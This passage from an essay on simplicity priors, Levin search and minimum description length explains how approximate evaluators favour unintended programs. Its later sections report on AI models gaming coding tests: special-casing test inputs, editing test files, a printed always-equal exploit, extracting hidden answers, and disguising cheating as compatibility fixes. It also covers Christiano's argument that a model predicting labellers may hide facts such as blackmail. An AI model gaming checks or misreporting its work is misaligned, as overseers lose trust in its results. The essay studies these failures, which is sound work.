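The dispute about running time was more substantial. One participant suggested AIXItl, a theoretical agent that compares all policies up to a given size, as a short recipe for achieving almost anything. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives its computation time as on the order of t × 2^l, where t and l are the limits on the policies' running time and size. The reply was that such an agent would need much more complexity, such as heuristics and better theorem provers, to work in a reasonable time. This is correct, and it doesn't contradict the bound,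 because K ignores running time. The length of a specification limits the length of the solution's shortest description, but a program that finishes in a reasonable time may need to be much longer.

### Sorting with a complete check

In Python, the ordering search with a complete check looks like this:

```
from itertools import*
def f(a):
 for y in permutations(a):
  if all(u<=v for u,v in zip(y,y[1:])):return y
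```

The library function `permutations` produces only rearrangements of the input, and the last line checks that they are in ascending order. The program has 107 characters, counting spaces and line breaks. A merge sort in the same compact style has 117:

```
def f(a):
 h=len(a)//2
 if h<1:return a
 b,c,r=f(a[:h]),f(a[h:]),[]
 while b and c:r+=[min(b,c).pop(0)]
 return r+b+c
```

The line that begins with `while` merges the sorted halves by repeatedly moving the smaller of the two front numbers to the result. At eight bits per character, merge sort is 80 bits longer than the search, so the search is about 10²⁴ times as probable under the simplicity prior.

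This ranking depends heavily on what the language provides. If the search has to build the rearrangements without the library, it grows by about 30 characters and becomes the longer program. Python also has a library function that merges two sorted lists, and a merge sort that imports it can be as short as 72 characters. But the search also gets shorter if the requirement is stated differently. The sorted list is the rearrangement that comes first in dictionary order, and a program that searches all rearrangements for it takes 54 characters. Calling Python's built-in sorting function, which none of these programs does, would be shorter still. The two kinds of program are close in length for sorting because good sorting methods are short, unlike good factoring methods.

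The two programs give the same answer for every input, because the check is complete, but their running times differ greatly. To sort 20 numbers, merge sort needs about 20 × log₂ 20, or 86, comparisons, while the search may have to try up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. For 200 numbers, merge sort needs about 1,529 comparisons, and the search may have to try up to about 8 × 10³⁷⁴ orderings.

### Adding running time to the definition

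Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define two standard measures that take running time into account. The first, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within a fixed number of steps, which may depend on the length of x. The second is Levin complexity, Kt:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log t : p prints x in t steps }

K^t sets a deadline and ignores time up to that point, whereas Kt has no deadline but always counts the time.

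Primes show how much K and Kt can differ. According to Lu and Oliveira, the fastest known algorithm guaranteed to find an n-bit prime without random choices takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Describing the algorithm and n takes about log n bits, so K of the prime it finds is tiny. But Kt also includes the logarithm of the running time, which adds about n/2 bits, so this algorithm only shows that Kt is at most about n/2. For n = 1,000, that bound is 500 bits plus a small term.

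There is also a converse, which Leonid Levin discovered. If some prime of n digits has a Kt of k bits, an algorithm can find such a prime in roughly 2^k steps. The algorithm is universal search, which can solve any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) presents it as a loop:

1. Start with a time allowance t of 2 steps.
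2. Run every program p for at most t × 2^(−length(p)) steps, and check any output it produces.
3. If an output is a correct solution, halt. Otherwise double t and repeat.

The shares in each round add up to at most t, by the Kraft inequality. A program of l bits that needs s steps gets enough time once t reaches 2^l × s. Because t doubles each round, all the earlier rounds together take no more than about as long as that one. Hutter bounds the total time by 2^l times the sum of the program's running time and the time needed to check its result. Universal search therefore reaches programs in order of length plus the logarithm of running time, the same sum that Kt minimizes. Hutter's encyclopedia entry describes Kt as the logarithm of universal search's running time, excluding the checking. This description also explains why a computer can calculate Kt.

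Universal search is a property-encoding program. It contains a test and a loop, so its length is K(P) plus a constant, but it searches through programs instead of outputs. For sorting, it would eventually find merge sort, which is 117 characters (936 bits) long, so the search would take about 2^936 times as long as running merge sort. That factor does not grow with the list, so universal search would be faster than searching through orderings for lists of more than about 160 numbers, although neither would finish in practice.

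### The speed prior

Just as the simplicity prior turns length into a weight, a speed prior turns length and time into one. Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, introduced the original version while asking which of all computable universes we are likely to inhabit. He started from a modified universal search that checks nothing and simply computes everything. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − length(p)) steps. Each phase costs about twice as much as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the weight:

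S(x) = sum over phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x in phase i)

This satisfies his guiding assumption that the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a version with a more direct connection to Kt. It gives each program p that prints x in t steps the weight

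2^(−length(p)) / t

They also show that Schmidhuber's original prior is, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2^(−2 × length(p)) / t. Length counts twice, so running time matters even less relative to length than it does in Kt.

Both priors predict well when a fast program generates the data. When some program computes the sequence in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length), the expected number of errors grows only logarithmically with the length. Filan and colleagues give an algorithm that computes Schmidhuber's prior in exponential time and their own in doubly exponential time, and they prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time.

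### A logarithmic charge is small

A computer that had performed a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have run about 4 × 10²⁶ steps by now. Kt would add about 88 bits to a program's score for that running time, the same as for eleven characters of program text. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) calls information growth at this logarithmic rate extremely slow and argues that we never notice its effect in everyday life.

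In the sorting example with 20 numbers, Levin's measure adds about 61 bits for the running time of the ordering search and 6 for that of merge sort, if we count one step per ordering and one per comparison. The search program is 80 bits shorter, which outweighs the 55-bit difference in running time, so the search still scores better. This holds for every list of up to 25 numbers, although at a billion orderings per second a list of 25 could take about 490 million years. Under Schmidhuber's version of the speed prior, which counts the 80 bits twice, the search scores better for lists of up to 41 numbers.

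Longer lists reverse the ranking. For 200 numbers, the running-time term is about 1,235 bits larger for the ordering search than for merge sort, far more than the search saves by being a shorter program. Adding more lists of the same length has no such effect, because sorting a thousand lists of 20 numbers instead of one multiplies both running times by a thousand and leaves the difference at 55 bits.

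Schmidhuber proved that slow programs lose all their influence in the long run, and Filan and colleagues proved the same for their prior. Suppose a program of l bits prints the first n symbols of a sequence in f(n) steps. All programs that take at least g(n) steps then have a combined weight of at most 2^l × f(n)/g(n) times the weight of this program. If g grows faster than f, this ratio tends to zero. But if l is 936, the ratio falls below 1 only when g(n) is more than 2^936 times as large as f(n), and practical data may never be long enough for that.

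### What a limit on running time removes

With a limit of a million steps, the ordering search can handle nine numbers, which have 362,880 orderings, but not ten. The limit rules out this search only if the data include lists of at least ten numbers.

However, a search doesn't have to go through the candidates blindly. The following program also stops only when its output passes the test, but it uses each failure to improve the candidate:

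```
def f(a):
 i=1
 while i<len(a):
  if a[i]<a[i-1]:a[i-1:i+1]=a[i],a[i-1];i=0
  i+=1
 return a
```

This sorting program scans the list from the start, swaps the first two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and starts again. Swaps only rearrange the input, and a scan that finds nothing to swap means the list is in order. A list of 20 numbers has at most 190 pairs in the wrong order, and each swap corrects one of them. Even a list of 20 in reverse order takes only 1,349 comparisons. At 92 characters, the program is also shorter than the 107-character search through orderings and the 117-character merge sort.

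| Program | Length in bits | Steps for 20 numbers | Length plus log of steps | Steps for 200 numbers | Length plus log of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering search | 856 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 917 | 8 × 10³⁷⁴ | 2,101 |
| Swapping search | 736 | 1,349 | 746 | 1.3 million | 756 |
| Merge sort | 936 | 86 | 942 | 1,529 | 947 |

Levin's penalty for running time doesn't change the ranking of the swapping search and merge sort in practice, because merge sort would have the lower total only for lists of more than 2^100 numbers. A hard limit on running time can select merge sort, but only if it lies between the running times of the two programs. The limit would have to be between 86 and 1,349 comparisons for 20 numbers, and between 1,529 and 1.3 million for 200 numbers. To set such a limit, the designer has to know roughly how fast the intended program is.

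How well a search can do within a time limit depends on the test. The sorting test helps because a failure identifies two numbers to swap. If a test shows only whether a candidate passes, as with a combination lock, the search may have to try every candidate. Even that is fast when acceptable answers are common. About one in 693 numbers with 1,000 binary digits is prime, so a program that checks them in order with a fast primality test usually finds one after several hundred tries, although nobody has proved that it always will. A limit on running time would not exclude this program or the swapping search.

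In principle, a program can be both nearly as short and nearly as fast as possible. Hutter proves this for functions that have a formal specification. His program contains the shortest known version of the function, which may be extremely slow. In parallel, it searches through all proofs for faster programs that provably compute the same function, calculates time bounds for those found so far, and runs the one with the best bound. Not counting a constant delay and the time spent calculating these bounds, it takes at most five times the provable time bound of any provably correct program. It is a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program that provably computes the function.

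Applied to the ordering search, Hutter's construction would find merge sort and run it, although the final program would still contain only the slow version and the search for a better one. The obstacle is the constant delay, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the shortest proof that merge sort is correct and fast took 10,000 bits, the delay could exceed 2^10,000 steps. Hutter calls the constants tremendous and suggests that looking for programs that are fast on very large inputs may typically lead to ones that are slow on inputs of practical size. The conflict between short and fast programs disappears only for inputs far larger than anyone will use, so a realistic limit on running time still requires a longer program.

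### What a limit on the search for programs removes

A limit on the learner's own computation can favor the search program over the intended mechanism. Suppose that, in some language, a program that states the requirement and loops through possible answers takes 30 bits, and the intended mechanism takes 60. A learner that tries a million programs per second in order of length would get through all the 30-bit programs in about 18 minutes, but would need about 36,500 years for the 60-bit ones. With a week of computing time, it could find the search program but not the mechanism, even if the mechanism would run a billion times faster.

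The learner also has to run each candidate on the inputs in the data, which can count against slow programs, but only if they are slow on those inputs. A designer might save time by testing candidates on lists of five numbers. Such a list has only 120 orderings, so the ordering search would pass quickly and the designer would not notice how slow it is on longer lists. Universal search takes both length and running time into account, but if the test list has 20 numbers, it still finds programs in the order of the totals in the table, with the swapping search first, the ordering search second and merge sort last.

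No learner can guarantee finding the shortest program in general. Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, studied the task of finding the shortest program that fits a description, which may list inputs and outputs or state any other property. He proved that no algorithm solves this task for any sufficiently varied collection of input-output descriptions, even if the programs must also run within a time bound that allows an arbitrary additive constant. For a finite list of inputs and outputs, an algorithm can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on a shortest program, as in the approximation of K from above. A learner with a limited budget has to stop at its best guess so far.

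A limited search can still succeed on small problems. Schmidhuber reports earlier experiments with a randomized version of universal search that wrote time-limited programs in a simple assembly-like language. Given a few training examples, these programs computed the weights of a neural network. On several toy problems, he says, the network generalized to unseen inputs better than traditional neural network learning could.

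Learners that improve one candidate program in small steps don't try programs in order of length. They might build a long program gradually if each part makes the answers a little better. A short program that loops over possible answers and tests each one may be harder to reach this way, since neither the loop nor the test is useful without the other. A tight search budget favours whatever the learner can reach early, so it favours the short program that states the requirement only if the learner tends to reach shorter programs first.

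### When the intended program wins

If each question has exactly one acceptable answer, any program that computes the answers can also test a proposed answer by computing the right one and comparing the two. The shortest test is therefore at most a constant longer than the intended program, and putting a loop around the test to make a search program adds another constant. So the intended program can be shorter than the shortest search program by at most the bits in a loop and a comparison, but it can be longer by any number of bits.

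Choosing the shortest program selects the intended one when no test of the answer is much shorter than the mechanism. For example, a test of a falling object's landing time would have to contain the same polynomial that predicts it, so adding a search around the test would only make the program longer.

Levin's criterion selects the intended program when its extra length in bits is less than the base-2 logarithm of how many times faster it runs. Running a million times faster makes up for about 20 extra bits, or less than three characters. A hard limit selects the intended program when it meets the limit and every shorter program that fits the data does not. In all these cases, a learner with a limited budget must also be able to find the intended program.

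A designer can improve these odds by building parts of the intended mechanism into the language, such as a function for merging sorted lists. The designer can also record more in the data. If each example includes the partly sorted lists that merge sort produces, neither the ordering search nor the swapping search fits the data any longer. A program could still search for a sequence of lists that passes a test, but the test would have to specify how each list follows from the others and would probably be about as long as merge sort.

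## What happens when the requirement is checked only approximately

The sorting programs that search for an answer never return a wrong one, because their test is complete. Few requirements have such a test. Programmers usually check software on a limited number of inputs, for example, and many faults don't show up on any of them.

An approximate evaluator can lead to an unintended program in two ways. If it filters outputs or programs, it may accept a bad one. If it supplies the labels in the data, the program with the shortest total description may repeat the evaluator's mistakes.

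### Sorting without the second check

Suppose the evaluator for sorting checks only for ascending order. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so this program passes on every input:

```
f=lambda a:[]
```

The program that returns an empty list has 13 characters, or 104 bits. The shortest of the correct sorting programs described above takes 432 bits, and merge sort takes 936. It is also the fastest of these programs, so neither a limit on running time nor a speed prior removes it. Testing it on more lists doesn't help, because its output passes every time. A single recorded answer, such as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2, would eliminate it, but designers often rely on an evaluator because they have no recorded answers.

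The same thing happens when the incomplete check is inside the program. A program that searches all lists from shortest to longest and tests only for ascending order stops at the empty list. A search program is only slightly longer than its test (K(x) ≤ K(P) + O(1)), so leaving out part of the test shortens the program. MDL therefore favours the looser test unless the data include a case where that test gives the wrong result.

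The designer can add checks one at a time, but a short wrong program may pass until the test is complete:

| What the evaluator checks | A short program that passes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | `f=lambda a:[]` | 104 |
| Also the same length as the input | `f=lambda a:[0]*len(a)` | 168 |
| Also that every number comes from the input | `f=lambda a:a[:1]*len(a)` | 184 |
| Also that each number appears as often as in the input | a correct search through rearrangements | 432 |

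The program in the third row replaces every number in the input with the first one. Merge sort, the intended program, passes all four versions of the test, but the incomplete versions also accept shorter programs.

### How often an accepted output is good

A false-accept rate of one in a million sounds reliable, but whether it is low enough depends on how rare good outputs are. Suppose a search tries candidates in an order unrelated to their quality. A share g of them are good. The evaluator accepts every good candidate and a share ε of the bad ones. Any given candidate is then good and accepted with probability g, and bad and accepted with probability ε(1 − g). Since the search stops at the first candidate that passes,

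probability that the accepted output is good = g / (g + ε(1 − g))

Let g be the fraction of candidates that are good, and suppose the check accepts all of these and a fraction ε of the bad ones. If g is 2^(−40) and ε is 2^(−20), an accepted output has about a one in a million chance of being good. The search stops after about a million candidates on average, but it would take about a trillion to find a good one. An accepted output is as likely to be good as bad only when ε is about as small as g. At ε = 2^(−50), 99.9% of accepted outputs are good.

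Rejecting good outputs does less damage than accepting bad ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a more general formula for systems that generate many answers and submit one that passes. If the evaluator accepts only a share τ of the good outputs, τg replaces g in both places. Rejecting half of the good outputs therefore only lowers the probability in the example from one in a million to one in two million. Iyengar also shows that generating more candidates makes it more likely that something passes but doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are good, so a larger run budget can't make up for a poor evaluator.

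The chance that an accepted answer is bad depends on the assumed search order. In the sorting example the order raised that chance, because the empty list came first. A generator that often produces good answers lowers it. If half of its answers are good and the evaluator accepts 5% of the bad ones (ε = 5%), then about 95% of the accepted answers are good. On a harder problem where one answer in a thousand is good, only about 2% of the answers the same evaluator accepts are good.

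Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programs written by language models. They used two collections of programming tasks that have both basic tests and much more extensive ones. For each task they generated between 50 and 1,000 programs per model, then ran the extensive tests on those that passed the basic tests. Among the programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, even unlimited attempts filtered by the basic tests would not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

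Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a value to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the calculation ignored computing time. If the penalty is larger than the value, the best number for a weak model can be zero. They name proof checkers as an exception, because a formal proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. In the formula, ε is then zero, and a long enough search finds a good output whenever there is one that the checker accepts.

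### Using the evaluator on a constructed answer

Merge sort never tests the finished list, so an evaluator's false-accept rate has no effect on its output. A program that constructs its answers can still contain mistakes, and the same approximate evaluator is useful for catching them. Suppose such a program is right 99% of the time, and the evaluator again accepts one bad output in a million. If the program's mistakes are no more likely to pass than other bad outputs, only about one accepted answer in 100 million is wrong.

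The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases. The constructing program produces one candidate, which is probably good, while the blind search produces candidates, almost all of them bad, until one passes. The intended program's description length doesn't reflect this advantage.

But the designer still has to find the constructing program. If the only way to find it is to try programs until one passes an approximate evaluator, the same formula applies to programs instead of outputs, with g as the share of candidate programs that are good. Trying shorter programs first doesn't avoid the problem. Before reaching a 60-bit intended program, a learner may have to try as many as 2^59 shorter ones, and with ε at 2^(−20), about 550 billion of those would pass.

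### Choosing the highest score

Many evaluators score candidates instead of passing or failing them, and the search returns the candidate with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose three options are each worth 0, and the estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), and with a million it would be about 4.9. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest one favours options whose errors are positive.

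The effect is smaller when the options really differ in value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their article gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the errors, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, corrected from 0.22 in the original article. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

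The optimizer's curse doesn't by itself make selection harmful. If quality varies among the candidates as much as the errors in their scores do, and both follow normal distributions, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate reflects higher quality. A larger search still finds better candidates in this case, although they are not as good as their scores suggest.

Rare large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one output in a million triggers a fault in the scoring program and receives the maximum score, while good outputs score slightly less. A search through ten candidates has a one in 100,000 chance of finding such an output, but a search through ten million will almost certainly find one and return it. Under Iyengar's formula for this kind of selection, as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the winner is correct approaches the share of correct answers among the very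 highest scores, regardless of how well lower scores separate good answers from bad.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as uncertain and combine it with a prior for the true value. Suppose programs have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and one program scores 80 on an evaluator whose errors have a standard deviation of 20. Its expected quality is only 56, so a program with a precisely measured score of 70 is the better choice. If all the scores are equally uncertain and every candidate has the same prior, the correction lowers the expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction also requires a prior for quality. The simplicity prior can't serve as one, because a program's length doesn't indicate how good its outputs are. Someone who doesn't know that a scoring fault exists will probably not allow for errors as large as the ones it causes.

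### When the evaluator supplies the labels

Recorded labels would have eliminated the program that returns an empty list, but labels can be wrong. Suppose an evaluator labels a million inputs yes or no and gets 0.1% of them wrong. The intended program then disagrees with 1,000 labels. Specifying which 1,000 takes about 11,400 bits, which MDL adds to the intended program's length. A program that reproduces the evaluator's mistakes has no exceptions to list, so MDL selects it even if it is almost 11,400 bits longer than the intended one.

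It may not need nearly that many. Suppose the question is whether a list of numbers is in ascending order, and the script that produces the labels compares the numbers as text. In text order, 10 comes before 9. If most lists contain only numbers with the same number of digits, the script is rarely wrong, and its errors look random to anyone who doesn't know the cause. In Python, the intended program and the program that copies the script are:

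```
f=lambda a:a==sorted(a)
f=lambda a:a==sorted(a,key=str)
```

The copy is 8 characters, or 64 bits, longer. Six errors are enough to offset that, and after a million labels the copy's total description is more than 11,300 bits shorter.

If the errors are random, no short program predicts them, so the rival has to list the same exceptions as the intended program and gains no advantage. The intended program is at a disadvantage only when the errors follow from a mechanism that takes fewer bits to describe than the errors themselves. An evaluator's errors usually have a mechanism like this, such as a fault in a script, an instrument's limited range or a person's habits.

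### More data, independent evaluators and abstention

More labels from a flawed evaluator make this problem worse, because encoding the exceptions to the intended program takes about 0.0114 bits per label, while the rival program's extra length is fixed. With 100,000 labels, the exceptions take about 1,140 bits, so minimum description length selects the intended program over a rival that is 5,000 bits longer. Above about 440,000 labels, the exceptions take more than 5,000 bits, and the criterion selects the rival.

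More data do help eliminate programs that pass by luck, as in the Occam bound. If each of 2^59 shorter, wrong programs has at most an even chance of passing each independent test, the chance that any of them passes 70 tests is less than one in 2,000. The program that returns an empty list passes every such test, so adding more of them can't eliminate it.

Correcting labels can make MDL select the intended program if the designer corrects enough of them. Suppose the designer checks a random sample of the million labels and fixes every error in it. The program that copies the evaluator must then list those corrections as exceptions, and the intended program must list the remaining errors. If the copy is 5,000 bits longer than the intended program, the designer has to check more than a quarter of the labels before the intended program has the shorter total description. Checking 1% would reveal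 the fault to the designer but wouldn't change which program MDL selects.

Independent evaluators are much more effective. Suppose two evaluators each get 0.1% of the labels wrong, independently, and the designer keeps only the labels on which they agree. This discards about 2,000 labels and leaves an expected one error in a million. Listing that error takes about 20 bits instead of 11,400. In the search with g = 2^(−40), requiring two independent evaluators to accept an output raises the chance that it is good from one in a million to one in two, and requiring a third raises it to 99.9999%.

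These gains depend on the errors being independent. If the two evaluators share half of their labelling errors, about 500 errors remain, and listing them takes about 6,200 bits. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If the eight judges were independent and each accepted wrong answers half of the time, only 14% of the wrong answers would be accepted by six or more.

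A majority vote can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose each judge accepts each correct answer with probability 0.7 and each wrong one with probability 0.6. If half of the answers are correct, 54% of the answers a single judge accepts are correct. A majority vote among very many such judges accepts everything, so the share falls to 50%. Under Iyengar's condition, voting does harm when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In measurements of real judges, voting met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

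Abstention helps when the evaluator can recognize the cases it is likely to get wrong. If all 1,000 labelling errors fall among 10,000 unusual inputs, which make up 1% of the data, leaving those inputs unlabelled removes the intended program's entire penalty. The intended program and the copy then fit the remaining labels equally well, and MDL selects the shorter one, which may still be the copy. In the example with lists of numbers, MDL would select the intended program because it is 64 bits shorter.

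A search can also return nothing. With g = 2^(−40) and ε = 2^(−20), a search limited to 1,000 candidates returns a bad output less than 0.1% of the time. Its chance of finding a good one is about one in a billion, so it almost always returns nothing, but the designer then knows that it has failed.

### Program repair by deleting code

Automated program repair is an early practical case. Systems such as GenProg change a faulty program in many ways and keep a change, or patch, if the patched program passes a set of tests. GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi et al., 2015) examined the patches and found correct patches for only 2 of the 105 defects.

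Part of the problem was that some tests didn't check the program's output, only that it ended with exit code 0, the usual signal that no error has occurred. Running an empty Python file also gives exit code 0. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of GenProg's patches produced the right output even on the inputs in the tests.

GenProg had patches for 18 defects that gave correct outputs on all the test inputs, but most of these patches were wrong. Of 110 such patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning from a function early. Some removed features that the tests hardly covered, and some introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Its patches passed the tests for 27 defects and were correct for 3, at least matching GenProg on both counts.

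GenProg makes random edits and favours versions that pass more tests. It doesn't minimize description length, but the result resembles what MDL would select with these tests, because a deletion takes few bits to describe given the original program. Specifying which of 100,000 lines to delete takes about 17 bits, while a repair that adds 100 characters of new code takes up to 800.

Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg on the defects with incorrect patches, using corrected scripts and additional tests that exposed the faults. It found no patches. The better tests lowered the false-accept rate but did not give GenProg better candidates. At least 20 of the 105 defects had a correct patch in another repair system's search space, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. Prophet, a system that learned from human repairs which patches are likely to be correct, fixed 14 defects. In the formula's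 terms, it raised g by trying better candidates earlier.

### Special cases and short exploits

Coding tests are now used to evaluate language models, but a model can pass them without solving the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests to contradict the task description, so that no model could pass them honestly. It used 349 tasks based on real bug reports and 103 programming puzzles. One version altered a single expected value, for example by requiring f(2) to be 5 instead of 4. Another kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. The instructions told the models to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed.

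No correct program can pass these tests, so g is zero and every pass is a false acceptance. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the bug-report tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered value. These rates don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, where they can also pass honestly.

The models used several methods, which differ greatly in description length. Some programs recognized particular test inputs and returned the expected answers, a method that Zhong and colleagues call special-casing. Others returned an object that claims to be equal to anything. A minimal Python version of this exploit is:

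```
class Y:__eq__=lambda*a:1
f=lambda*a:Y()
```

This program passes any test that compares the output with an expected value, including two tests that contradict each other. It takes 40 characters (320 bits) however many tests there are. A lookup program takes 43 characters for nine tests, even when each input and answer is a single digit, and would take at least 32,000 bits for a thousand longer tests.

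MDL therefore protects against special-casing, given enough tests, but makes short exploits more likely to be selected. With a thousand tests, it selects an intended program of 5,000 bits over the stored answers by a wide margin, and it selects the 320-bit exploit over both.

Special-casing is also less harmful when only one test is wrong, because a program can solve the task properly and contain one extra line for the altered value. It is then wrong on one input, whereas the exploit never returns a usable answer. This is similar to MDL keeping the intended program and listing a faulty label as an exception. OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing when a single value was wrong. Anthropic's models mostly edited the test files, another method whose length need not grow with the number of tests.

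Some remedies leave the tests themselves unchanged. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, passes fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. Letting models stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Language models that read the records of successful cheating on the bug-report tasks detected 42% to 65% of it. They missed some cases in which the cheating model had described its change as necessary for compatibility with older code.

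How an evaluator scores exploits can greatly change a measurement. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half of the time. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. When METR counted detected cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust, and all of them depend on how much of the cheating it detected.

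### Tests that reject correct programs

False rejections can also favour an unintended program. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the benchmark that supplied the bug-report tasks in ImpossibleBench. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The audit covered only these difficult problems, so the percentages don't apply to the benchmark's full set of 500.

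In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A program that fixes the bug but uses another name fails. The name takes 14 characters, or 112 bits, and nothing about the task determines it. But a learner that has seen the original repair can supply the name from memory, so those bits don't add to the length of its program, just as the conditional complexity K(x|y) doesn't count information contained in y. OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 had seen original repairs. It solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced a parameter required by the tests but not by the description.

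Examining only failed solutions can't reveal incorrect ones that passed. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Many had tests that were too strict, but others had tests that let incomplete repairs pass. An automated review supervised by researchers labelled 4.1% of the tasks as having tests that were too lenient in this way. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the issue human engineers reported most often.

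## Truthful answers and predicted human answers, compared in bits

People who label training data also evaluate answers only approximately, and a program can match their labels by predicting what they will say. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared the length of such a program with the length of one that answers truthfully.

His example is a system that receives several days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" The training data pair footage and questions with people's answers about the later events. Two programs could fit these data. The intended model uses a model of the world to predict what will happen, and a translation between that model and natural language to put the prediction into words. The instrumental model uses the same world model to predict which answer the human labeller would give.

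The two programs give the same answers whenever the labellers are right. Suppose someone blackmails Alice and hides it so well that a labeller would notice nothing. Both programs use the same world model, which predicts the blackmail. The intended model reports it, but the instrumental model answers that all is well, because a labeller would give that answer.

### Ten thousand bits against one thousand

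Christiano supposes that the world model takes N bits, where N is about a trillion. Each program adds a "head", the part that turns the contents of the world model into an answer. The world model already includes people and the process that produces the training data, so the instrumental head only has to point to the answer that ends up in the data set. Christiano gives this head 1,000 bits. He gives the intended head 10,000 bits, because it needs rules that connect natural language to the world model.

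These numbers are illustrative. At eight bits per character, 10,000 bits is only 1,250 characters, and the rules for a whole language would presumably take far more. The argument holds if the intended head is the longer one. With Christiano's figures, the intended model takes N + 10,000 bits and the instrumental model takes N + 1,000. The difference is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but it makes the instrumental model 2^9,000 times as probable under the simplicity prior. Adding correct labels doesn't help, because both models fit them, and predictable labelling errors lengthen only the intended model's description, by adding exceptions to it.

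The instrumental model is much like a property-encoding program. It identifies the output by a short description, "what the labeller would say", and uses the world model to compute which answer fits.

### Language that the world model already contains

One objection is that the intended head should be much shorter than 10,000 bits. Its length is conditional on the world model, which must contain a lot of information about what words mean if it can predict human speech. If the head can reuse that information, it might shrink to about the length of the instrumental head.

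Evan Hubinger, who worked with Christiano on these ideas, considers this very plausible in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). In his version, both programs deduce statements from a world model. The instrumental head looks for a statement of the form "the human answers A to question Q" and treats the question as a string of characters. The intended head has to represent what the question means, so it benefits more from any knowledge of language in the world model.

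Hubinger also describes two kinds of world model for which the objection fails. The first predicts people neuron by neuron. It determines what they will say, but it may contain nothing that a short head could easily use as a dictionary. The second models people more abstractly and has an explicit procedure for turning facts into sentences, but that procedure includes human mistakes. The shortest way to reuse the procedure is to copy it whole, and the resulting head gives the labeller's answers. Christiano likewise saw no clear way to shorten the translation without bringing back the faults of the instrumental model.

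Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that the two heads are equally long. Neither the data nor the description length would then determine which one is selected.

### Recovering the cost of the translation

Christiano's proposed repair relies on the fact that a known condition shortens a description. Specifying a number from 1 to 1,024 takes 10 bits. If the recipient already knows that the number is a multiple of 8, only 128 candidates remain, and specifying one takes 7 bits. The condition saves log₂ 8 = 3 bits because one candidate in eight meets it. A condition saves more bits when fewer candidates meet it.

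In the repair, a single program has both heads on top of one world model, and the condition is that the heads agree. The description has three steps:

1. Collect a data set in which the labellers' answers are right, so that the truthful answer and the predicted human answer coincide.
2. Specify both heads and half of the world model, leaving out all the facts about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
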